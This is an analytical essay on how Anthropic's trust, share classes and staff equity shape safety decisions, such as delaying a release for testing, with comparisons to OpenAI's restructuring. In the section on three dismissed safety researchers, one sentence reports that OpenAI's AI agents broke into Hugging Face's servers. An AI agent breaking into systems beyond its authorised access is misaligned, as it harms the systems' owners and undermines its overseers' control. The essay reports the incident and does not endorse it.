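Anthropic's trust had four trustees in the autumn of 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, both joined that year. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the fifth place was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, had left in August to become Anthropic's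 first chief global affairs officer. His move shows that a trustee who owns no shares might still hope for a senior job at Anthropic, though it is not evidence that he was too friendly to the company as a trustee.

### The founders' share and the other classes

When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, its founders received a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many new shares the company issues. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported that the arrangement was meant to help protect them from pressure by outside shareholders.

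| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors, with a condition on one of them |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | A few specified matters |
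| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose, so the founders can normally fill those seats. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that public investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote.

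Just after the offering, Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's main suppliers, together owned 28% of the company but had no general votes. If they sell their Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares become Class A and gain votes. The founders would still keep their 50.1% of the vote, because Class A holders together can never have more than 49.9%. Suppliers can still influence Anthropic through their contracts, although Zinner notes that the contracts alone do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

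The founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. If they give away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, they will own about 2% of the company and still have a majority of the general vote.

### The seventh seat

The trust may not control Anthropic's board, even though it has four directors to the founders' three. Ortutay reports that the trust needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove one of its four directors, and that the founders will probably control that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one person or group has more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic describes itself as a controlled company in its prospectus.

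If the committee refuses, the employees decide. This applies both when the trust names someone for the seat and when it tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article. The employees would presumably vote with their Class E shares. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that they lose these shares if they go to work for a rival.

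The trust can therefore count on three of the seven seats, and it needs the agreement of either the committee or the staff to be sure of a majority. Under the 2023 plan, it would eventually have elected three of five directors.

There is a reasonable argument for such a limit, since trustees can misjudge a risk or misunderstand the business, and with an unchecked majority they could act on the mistake. Fortune reported on a paper by the law professor Jesse Fried and others that describes a "Ben & Jerry's risk", the danger that people appointed to guard a mission will harm investors and also defeat the mission. But at Anthropic, the founders hold the first check on the trustees, who are supposed to check the founders' decisions.

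### How a dispute over testing would go

Suppose the trustees want the three months of testing, but Anthropic's managers want to release the model, and the three directors the founders elected side with the managers. The result then depends on the four directors the trust elects. The one who needs the committee's consent appears in the table as the "seventh director".

| Trust-elected directors who want testing | Board vote | What the trust can do next |
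|---|---|---|
| All four | 4–3 for testing | It has already won |
| All except the seventh director | 4–3 for release | Try to remove the seventh director, with the committee or the staff deciding |
| The seventh director and two others | 4–3 for release | Replace the third without anyone's consent |
| None | 7–0 for release | Replace three directors, then try to replace the seventh |

In the second case, the committee would probably protect a director who had just voted with the founders, and the employees would then decide. Some employees may be the researchers who asked for the testing, while others may think their shares will be worth more if the model is released now.

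Even in the third case, the trustees might act too late. They would have to learn about the dispute, agree among themselves and find a new director, while the company could release the model the next day. The new director would also have to use their own judgment, because directors owe their duties to the company and cannot simply follow the trust's orders.

The board may never vote on the question. The trust can stop company decisions, as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal article in German, says, but only indirectly. Under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They cannot order a test or veto a release. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that trustees who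 disagree with the directors would have to go to the trouble of removing them and might not be able to remove a majority.

The trustees have some softer powers. They advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, and the *Public Benefit Report* (Anthropic, 2026) ends with a commentary from the trust. A trustee could also do the company real damage by resigning over a skipped safety test and saying so publicly. The company must notify the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares, but cutting short a safety test may not count as one of those steps.

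The trust's position was weaker still in the weeks before the listing. It was meant to choose four of the seven directors, but one of its four, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May 2026 and the trust had not filled the seat by late October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He could therefore have decided the matter if the board had split evenly over the testing in October.

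### Who can change or overrule the trust

The 2023 design included a failsafe that lets a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* said the required majority would increase as the trust gained power, because there would be less need by then to correct early mistakes. But Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement, so outsiders could not tell how large the majority had to be.

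The charter that loops examined in October 2026 gave other shareholders no power to overrule the trust. Turning the Class T share into ordinary stock required the consent of the trust and large majorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any power to dissolve the trust must come from the trust agreement. Later that month, Anthropic published that agreement, and a separate one among the founders, with its prospectus.

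The founders' new share also makes the failsafe less useful to outside investors. If votes on the failsafe are counted like votes on other general decisions, investors with 49.9% could not use it without the founders' support. The founders could not use it alone either if it requires much more than half the votes.

Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. The employees' vote on the seventh director is one way that could happen. People who rely on the trust to protect the mission therefore have more reason to worry about the founders and employees siding against the trust than about hostile investors.

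The trustees also have duties of their own. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the company could enforce these duties, as could groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake. They mentioned no such right for the public. If the trustees neglected the public's interest, the company they oversee and its investors would be best placed to sue them.

The balance would change if the founders left. Their share lapses when fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it and 90 days have passed. If the remaining founders cannot reach a majority on how to vote, the share follows the votes of the Class A holders. The trust's share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. But he thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

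The trust's choice of directors supports that view. Its directors include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. They know how to supervise a large company, but the founders know far more about AI. A founder might well want the three months of testing and have to persuade one of the trust's directors to agree.

### OpenAI's changes of structure

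OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders wanted more money than donors were likely to give, so they created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and limited what investors could earn from it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and any returns beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

For example, an investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If that stake earned $5 billion, the other $4 billion would go to the nonprofit. The cap would make no difference if OpenAI was only moderately successful. Its purpose was to give the public most of the money if AI turned out to be extraordinarily profitable.

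The rules were also meant to keep the nonprofit's board independent. Only a minority of its directors could own a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The rules gave the board more legal protection than Anthropic's trust has ever had, but they did not prevent Sam Altman's return after the board dismissed him in 2023.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. After talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, when the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

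The restructuring removed the cap on profits, so the investor in the example could now keep the whole $5 billion. The Foundation exchanged its claim on the largest gains for about 26% of the shares, worth around $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

### The OpenAI Foundation's control of the company

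The Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors through a special class of stock called Class N. Anthropic uses the same name for its shares that have no general votes. The Foundation would keep this power even if sales of new OpenAI shares made its 26% stake much smaller. Microsoft owns slightly more of OpenAI than the Foundation does but cannot appoint the board.

On paper, the Foundation has more power over the three months of testing than Anthropic's trust does. Its Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can stop a release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. The Foundation does not have to replace a director first. In safety and security decisions, the company's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests.

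But the Foundation and the company began with nearly identical boards. All the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except for Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee. Kolter can attend the company board's meetings and receive its papers, but he cannot vote.

This overlap weakens the Foundation's power to dismiss directors. If the company's board skipped the testing, the Foundation could replace it, but most of those voting to do so would be removing themselves. Everyone on the safety committee except Kolter had also been a director of the company, responsible for its finances. One advantage of the overlap is that the Foundation's directors will probably know about the dispute in time to act.

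The agreements with the states required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who were not on the company's board. Kolter counts as one. Two independent directors can ask awkward questions and make a disagreement public, but they would lose a vote if all the other directors opposed them.

The Foundation also benefits when OpenAI's shares rise, because it depends on the company's success for most of the money it will give away. Anthropic, by contrast, kept its trustees' pay and powers separate from its financial results. In October 2025, a delay that reduced OpenAI's value by 1% would have cost the Foundation about $1.3 billion. Its directors would not lose that money personally, but they might reasonably consider the medical research it could have funded.

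Fried argues that the restructuring does not solve the underlying problem, because it still relies on a small group of guardians to recognise when the mission is at stake and to act sensibly. A stake in the company may make them less likely to damage it by accident, but it also gives them a reason to let a profitable release go ahead.

### What California and Delaware can do

Because the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise OpenAI's nonprofit, either could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. They used that influence while reviewing the plan. In September 2025 they wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to chatbots, said its safeguards had not worked, and asked for better protection for young users. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware's, Kathleen Jennings, issued a statement of no objection to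 the new structure.

These documents set out the safety committee's powers and the rule that safety decisions must consider only the mission. OpenAI also promised to remain in California and to give notice before making important changes to its governance. With that notice, an attorney general could object or sue before a change took effect.

The states cannot supervise OpenAI's day-to-day decisions. The committee decides whether a model needs more testing, and an attorney general would probably not know about a dispute over that decision unless someone at the company reported it. The states also had their greatest influence in 2025, when OpenAI needed them to accept its plan. They can now try to enforce what OpenAI promised, but they would find it harder to demand anything new.

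Still, the public has at least some indirect influence over OpenAI through attorneys general. Anthropic has never been a nonprofit, so no attorney general has the same authority over its founders or its board.

### Whether founder control protects the mission

Founder control is common in technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years of trading. Investors have therefore had little financial reason to refuse such terms, though founders with promising companies may find it easier to demand them.

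At Anthropic, the founders' share protects the company against investors. A hedge fund could complain about the company's spending, as one did at Etsy, but could not threaten to vote out the directors. Shareholders cannot stop the founders from paying for three months of testing.

They cannot hold the founders accountable for it either. The share protects whatever the founders decide, and the founders may have their own reasons to hurry. Each would still have shares worth about $4 billion at the offer price after giving away the promised 80%. They may also want to beat a rival, or believe that the world is safer if Anthropic has the best model. A founder who makes a serious mistake for any of these reasons will be very hard to remove.

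Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, control Alphabet, whose charter has no public purpose. They have just over half of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, but they own much less than half of the company. This lets them ignore investors who want quick profits. Founder control did not help the leaders of DeepMind, the AI company Google bought in 2014, get a separate legal structure. They asked for one for years, partly because they thought one company should not control very powerful AI, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing.

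xAI had a public purpose as well as a powerful founder, and the purpose lasted little more than a year. Elon Musk set the company up in March 2023, and Nevada's records show that it had given up its benefit-corporation status by 9 May 2024. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own public mission. xAI later merged with his social media company, X, and became part of SpaceX in 2026. Neither a trust nor a nonprofit had any power to object.

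Anthropic's founders would find it harder to do the same. In Delaware, a company's board must normally approve a charter change before shareholders vote on it. The founders have enough votes to win the shareholder vote, but they can count on only three of the seven directors on a full board, so they would have to persuade at least one director elected by the trust.

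## What staff and leaders are rewarded for

Directors who favour three more months of testing still rely on employees to warn them about the model and to run the tests. A librarian who spends library funds on latchkey children loses none of her own money, but an AI company employee who argues for a delay may well lose some, because most of the leading developers pay their staff partly in shares.

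### When one task pays better than another

The standard account of this problem is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). It begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right, and that a fixed salary can be the best contract even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

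When a job has several tasks, a bonus for one task changes how people divide their time as well as how hard they work. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonus should be for any task that competes with it.

Suppose an employee of an AI company divides their effort between revenue work, a, such as preparing a model for sale, and benefit work, b, such as looking for dangers to people outside the company. The effort costs the employee

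½a² + ½b² + 0.5ab

The last term means each kind of work is more tiring for someone who already does a lot of the other. The employee gets a reward of 1 per unit of revenue work and 0.2 per unit of benefit work. Benefit work brings some reward because preventing an accident also protects the share price.

An employee who cares only about these rewards chooses a = 1, because any more revenue work would cost them more than it earned. Each unit of benefit work would then cost at least 0.5 and earn only 0.2, so they do none (b = 0). They will do some only if personal commitment makes each unit worth more than another 0.3 to them. If the company doubles the reward for revenue work, a rises to 2 and each unit of benefit work costs at least 1, so commitment must add more than 0.8.

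R is the reward for revenue work, and S is the company's reward for benefit work plus the employee's personal commitment to it. An employee who does both kinds of work chooses a = (R − 0.5S)/0.75 and b = (S − 0.5R)/0.75. In the table, the company's reward for benefit work is always 0.2.

| Reward for revenue work | Value added by commitment | Revenue work | Benefit work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
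| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The employee is equally committed in the second and third rows, but stops doing benefit work when revenue work pays twice as much. This cannot happen in Besley and Ghatak's model, where the worker has only one project, so a bonus and a sense of mission encourage the same effort. The last row shows that a company can get more benefit work by paying less for revenue work, but it loses a lot of revenue work.

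The result depends on the two tasks competing. If they helped each other, so that the last term in the cost was −0.5ab, an employee with no commitment would choose a benefit-work level of about 0.93 under the original rewards. Anthropic's claim that commercial success supports its safety research implies that the tasks help each other. That may be true over several years, but the tasks compete during the three months of testing because the company cannot sell the model while holding it back.

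Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed to evidence from ordinary businesses. Electronics companies tended to use their own sales staff instead of independent agents where each person's sales were hard to measure. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit, while franchisees, who own their restaurants, kept at least 90% of any extra sales. Franchisees also benefit from the restaurant's long-term value, so they have a reason not to ruin it for quick sales. These patterns fit the theory but do not rule out other explanations.

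### Shares and salaries

Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity when the company listed, an average of about $44 million each (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). If that total includes the founders' shares, which were worth about $140 billion at the offer price, the average for everyone else is about $17 million. Early employees presumably have much more than recent recruits.

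Salaries are small by comparison. Anthropic was advertising base pay of $320,000 to $405,000 for senior software engineers, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026).

The $1.7 billion that the delay might cost Anthropic is about 0.1% of the company's value at the offer price, so an engineer with a salary of $400,000 and $20 million in shares would lose a little over $20,000. But investors might also take the delay as a sign that Anthropic was falling behind. If the share price fell by 2%, the engineer would lose $400,000, a year's salary.

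Shares are still a better incentive for caution than a commission on sales. Like the franchisee, an employee with shares has a reason to worry about the company's future, and a serious accident could destroy much of the company's value. However, harm to outsiders lowers the share price only if investors expect the company to pay for it through lawsuits, fines or lost customers.

Shares may also have less effect on daily work than the worked example suggests, because one engineer among thousands can hardly move the price. Shares probably matter more when staff act together, such as by signing a petition or threatening to resign.

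Dina (2026) reports in *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* that Anthropic's employees could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading. They still have a large interest in the share price, but the sale gives many of them enough money to resign over a decision they think is dangerous. It also lets committed people leave because they are tired. Palazzolo raised the possibility that many would leave in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, published on the day of the listing.

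OpenAI also pays its staff in equity. In October 2025, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a $500 billion valuation. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock market listing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. A listing would make the employees' remaining shares much easier to sell.

Companies without a public benefit in their charters pay in much the same way as companies with one, such as Anthropic. Alphabet has given its chief executive shares that depend on how its stock performs against the stocks of other large companies. Fore reports that the stock market listing of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, left about 400 current and former employees with stakes of more than $100 million each.

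### Whether giving shares away removes the interest in their price

In January 2026, Fortune (2026) put the net worth of each of Anthropic's founders at about $3.7 billion. At the offer price, each would be worth more than that even after giving away 80% of their shares.

The pledge reduces each founder's personal interest in the share price by four-fifths. A 1% fall from the offer price would cost a founder about $40 million of the roughly $4 billion they plan to keep, which they may hardly notice. It would also take about $160 million from the causes they plan to support. A founder who cares about malaria or animal welfare could see a high share price as a moral good, and a three-month delay as harmful to the people the money would have helped.

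Until founders hand over the shares, they also decide when to give and to whom. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account that takes ownership of a gift while the donor recommends how to use it. According to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Dario Amodei had at least 4.6 million shares in such funds by the end of September 2026. He still votes those shares, which make up about 2% of the shares listed under his name.

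About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a scheme in which the company matches their gifts of pledged shares. The scheme cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which draws on the prospectus. The company apparently matched early recruits' pledges three to one, on up to half of their grant. For people who joined from 2025, the match seems to have been one to one, on up to a quarter.

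Here is what a 1% fall in the share price would cost an employee with a $20 million grant, and the charities they support, if the company matches in shares:

| | Loss to the employee | Loss to the charities |
|---|---|---|
| No pledge | $200,000 | None |
| Pledges a quarter, matched one for one | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Pledges half, matched three for one | $100,000 | $400,000 |

The most generous pledge halves the employee's own loss but raises the combined loss to the employee and the charities from $200,000 to $500,000. An employee who cares about the charities as much as about their own money would therefore have a stronger reason to protect the share price after pledging. Pledging makes people's interest in the price less selfish, which is valuable, but does not remove it.

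Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund works in a similar way. The board may add up to 2% of the company's shares to the fund each time the share price stays 50% above the previous milestone. At the first milestone, $124.50, another 2% would be worth about $45 billion. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) presents this growth as an advantage, because a larger company can dedicate more to the public. The company also contrasts the fund with the escalating share awards that technology companies commonly give their executives.

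That is a real difference, since a rising price adds to the fund instead of triggering larger awards for the chief executive. But the milestones depend on what investors will pay for Anthropic, so a reckless release that pleased investors would add as much to the fund as a careful one. The board also decides how to spend the fund's money until it approves another arrangement. Directors considering whether to delay a release could therefore be weighing the delay against charitable projects they chose themselves.

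### Whether pay weakens commitment

Research on public employees gives some reason to doubt the worked example's assumption that commitment stays the same when pay rises. In 1990 the public administration scholars James Perry and Lois Wise described "public service motivation", a disposition to respond to motives found mainly in public institutions, such as a wish to serve the public interest. They expected people with more of it to seek public jobs, perform better in them and need less financial reward. Later surveys have often found the expected link with performance, but many rely on employees' descriptions of themselves.

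Experiments have tested more directly whether payment drives out the wish to help. In an Israeli study that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000, pairs of students went from door to door collecting for charity:

- Students who received no payment collected about 239 shekels per pair.
- Students whom the researchers promised an extra 1% of the total collected about 154.
- Students whom they promised 10% collected about 219.

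A small payment seems to have made the students think of the work as a badly paid job. A larger payment mostly offset this effect but worked no better than paying nothing.

A Swedish experiment is closer to Anthropic's donation scheme. In a study published in 2008, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson offered people about $7 to become blood donors. The offer almost halved the number of women who volunteered and made no clear difference among men. When people could give the $7 to charity instead, the effect on women disappeared. This suggests that Anthropic's match may help employees keep seeing themselves as working for a cause, even though they still have an interest in the share price.

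High pay can also change who applies. In Uganda, Erika Deserranno found that advertising higher earnings for community health workers discouraged the applicants who cared most about helping others, because it made the job seem less useful to the community. But when Ernesto Dal Bó and his colleagues varied the salary for jobs in a public development programme in Mexico, the higher salary attracted more able applicants who were at least as committed to public service.

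None of these experiments involved rewards close to $20 million in shares, so they are not conclusive evidence of how Anthropic's staff behave. The Israeli results suggest that large rewards may be effective at encouraging the work they reward. Even if employees stay just as committed, high rewards for revenue work can mean they need more commitment to choose other work.

Anthropic's leaders seem to share the concern. Fore cites reports that Amodei worries about keeping people who care about the mission. According to these reports, interviewers now ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous website that they had answered honestly that they would not be happy.

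The question is a good one, but some candidates pay more than $4,000 for interview coaching, so it may mostly select people who know the right answer.

### Altman's removal and return

The largest known case of employees at an AI company acting together came at OpenAI in November 2023. They had joined a company whose operating agreement included the rule that the mission and the principles of the OpenAI Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" (Frazier, 2025, *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*).

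On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him, and one of its executives had promised to match their pay. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. By Wednesday, OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

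OpenAI's employees had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy some of the employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. The crisis put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead a few months after Altman returned. Altman had said he owned no shares in OpenAI, so the financial pressure came more from the staff and investors than from him.

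But there are other good explanations for the letter:

- **Loyalty to Altman.** Many employees liked him and had worked with him for years.
- **Anger at the directors.** The board gave staff almost no details, so they had little reason to trust its judgement.
- **Concern for the mission.** The employees wrote that the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Someone who thought OpenAI was the safest developer could have signed to save it.
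- **Pressure from colleagues.** When nearly everybody in an office has signed a letter, refusing becomes awkward.

Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to remove Altman but then signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the decision. The 700 must also have included recent recruits with few shares to sell, whose signatures are hard to explain by money alone. Even with Microsoft's offer to match their pay, staff risked losing money by threatening to leave, because leaving could have destroyed the value of the OpenAI shares they already held. Business Insider later quoted an employee who said nobody had wanted to go to Microsoft.

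This was also not a clear choice between safety and profit. A law firm reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board. According to the company's March 2024 summary, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed Altman, later said he had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, among other things.

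The episode is therefore only moderate evidence that money guided the staff. It is stronger evidence that a future board could face the same pressure from employees with large stakes, whatever their motives, if it removed a chief executive for refusing to allow three months of testing.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Equity can also affect what people say after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and in some cases not to reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned, or the chance to sell it.

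Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign the agreement. He said the equity he risked was about 85% of his family's net worth. If researchers think a company has skipped necessary tests, their best remaining option may be to resign and tell the public, and the agreements made that very expensive.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that bore his signature and gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. OpenAI released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it and told them they could keep their equity.

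Employees deciding whether to speak could not have known whether OpenAI would carry out the threat, though the company may well be right that it never did. Nobody can count the people who stayed quiet. Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had banned criticism of the company, and said that Anthropic would not enforce those terms.

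### The dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

Employees who stay can lose their jobs as well as money. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI publicly defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. News outlets had reported the dismissals a week earlier, including Tech Times UK in *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). Chan (2026) gives the fullest account of both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

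OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three people it dismissed broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details of what they had done.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

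Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the three shared and which rules applied. A company that builds powerful AI has good reasons, including safety, to keep some information secret. A researcher asked to help an outside investigator could plausibly share more than a manager wanted.

The dismissals could affect other employees even if OpenAI was right. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had already discouraged staff from disagreeing openly. Safety staff who think a misjudged conversation with an evaluator could end their careers have less reason to talk to evaluators. In the worked example, this would lower the reward for benefit work, perhaps below zero. Clear written rules on what staff may share would reduce that fear while preserving confidentiality.

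### Paying for safety

Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests several ways for a company to protect work that the share price does not reward. One is to divide the jobs, so that the people who decide whether a model is safe enough have no responsibility for sales and receive a fixed salary with no shares. They found that it is generally best to give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. An AI company would have to offer its testers very large salaries to match the shares they could get elsewhere. Their managers would also need to be free of sales and share-price incentives, or the testers could do excellent work and still be overruled.

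A company can also use a rule instead of a reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that employers rely heavily on restrictions when they cannot easily judge performance. If Anthropic required three months of testing before every major release, no employee would have to give up a bonus to ask for it. The rule would work as long as the people who could change it left it in place, and at Anthropic those people also own shares.

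The most direct method is to pay leaders for safety. Microsoft tried this after a US government review board criticised its security in 2024. From its next financial year, a third of the individual-performance part of senior leaders' bonuses depended on their work on cybersecurity. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have announced anything similar.

Microsoft's scheme affected only a small part of its leaders' pay. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, received about $79 million for the 2024 financial year, roughly $71 million of it in shares. Leaders could earn a modest bonus for security, but much more from anything that raised the share price. Microsoft's directors also had to use their own judgement to assess each leader's security work, because no accounting figure measures the attacks a company has prevented.

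## Whether public benefit can be measured

A company that wants public benefit to guide its staff the way profit does faces the same difficulty as Microsoft with nearly everything its charter promises. The commercial side of the business is much easier to judge because it has prices.

### A car maker without prices

Moore and Khagram imagine a car manufacturer who knows all his costs but not what his cars sell for. He could ask buyers how much they liked the cars, or engineers whether the cars were well made, but he could not tell whether the cars were worth more than the steel and labour that went into them.

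Suppose a carmaker can build a small car for $20,000 and a van for $28,000. If the car sells for $22,000 and the van for $35,000, the carmaker earns $2,000 on each car and $7,000 on each van, so it should probably build more vans. Without the sale prices, it knows only that vans cost more to build, and it might stop making them. It can still look for savings, but it can't tell whether a cheaper seat saves more than it loses in sales.

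Public managers are in much the same position, because nobody pays a market price for a safer street. Moore and Khagram describe what they use instead:

- **Social outcomes**, such as less crime. These are what the public wants, but they are expensive to measure, may appear years later, and often have several causes.
- **Client satisfaction**, which Moore had already rejected as a definition of public value.
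- **Outputs**, such as inspections carried out or safety tests run. Managers can count these cheaply and early, which helps them supervise staff, but the count doesn't show whether the work did any good.

A school's outputs include lessons, free meals and careers advice, while the outcome people hope for is adults who can build good lives. Moore and colleagues suggest that managers apply a "giggle test" by asking whether their outputs could plausibly lead to the outcome. Publishing safety research would pass, but so would many activities that turn out to achieve nothing.

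An AI company has prices for what it sells but none for its effects on everyone else. In the dispute over three months of testing, the finance staff can estimate the lost revenue at $1.7 billion, but the safety staff have no comparable figure for the benefit of testing. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this imbalance makes it risky to reward measurable work.

### Moore's public value account

In *Recognizing Public Value*, Moore (2013) tried to give public managers something closer to a company's accounts. One side of his public value account lists the resources an agency uses and any unintended harm it causes. The other lists what it achieves, including progress on its mission, client satisfaction and fair treatment of people.

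An account of public value should include the state authority used as well as the money spent. *Public Value Accounting* (Moore, 2014) gives the example of clean air. A government can pay factories to stop polluting or order them to stop. The order looks cheaper if the account includes only money, but it takes away some of the owners' freedom. Moore admitted that nobody can yet measure authority well, although people can often tell when one policy uses more of it than another.

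William Bratton, who ran New York's police in the mid-1990s, is one of the managers in the 2013 book. His department tracked crime closely, and crime fell quickly, but complaints about police conduct rose. Moore's account can include both results but gives no way to weigh one against the other, so it cannot show how many burglaries the police would have to prevent to make up for one wrongful search.

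Moore left such weights to the public, acting through democratic government, and expected the weights to change. Citizens, for example, sometimes want the police to concentrate on serious offenders and at other times want a quick response to every call. He thought a public decision deserved more respect if the people it affected had taken part and had enough time to consider it.

The article *Is "We" Singular?* questions whether a "public as a whole", distinct from the individuals in it, can judge value. This doubt is reasonable even for a single town. Humanity has no equivalent of a town meeting, so an AI company's directors have to decide for themselves how to weigh what different people value.

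Cost-benefit analysis adds up what each person would pay for a result, while programme evaluation checks whether a programme achieved its goal. Moore thought evaluation was better in principle for government because elected representatives set the goal, but it loses that advantage when a company sets its own.

### An account for one AI release

Here is a rough account for the first year of the model in the running example. A private company has no state authority to use, but it can also take away people's choice by exposing them to a risk they never accepted. The account therefore lists that risk among the costs in place of state authority. An entry is "measurable" if somebody could count it, "estimable" if experts could defend a range, and "disputed" if they would disagree about what to count or how much it matters.

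| Side | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Money spent on training, computing and testing | Measurable |
| Cost | Fraud and other common misuse | Estimable |
| Cost | Earnings lost by workers whom the model replaces | Estimable |
| Cost | Risk of catastrophe to people who never accepted it | Disputed |
| Result | What customers pay | Measurable |
| Result | What customers gain beyond the price | Estimable |
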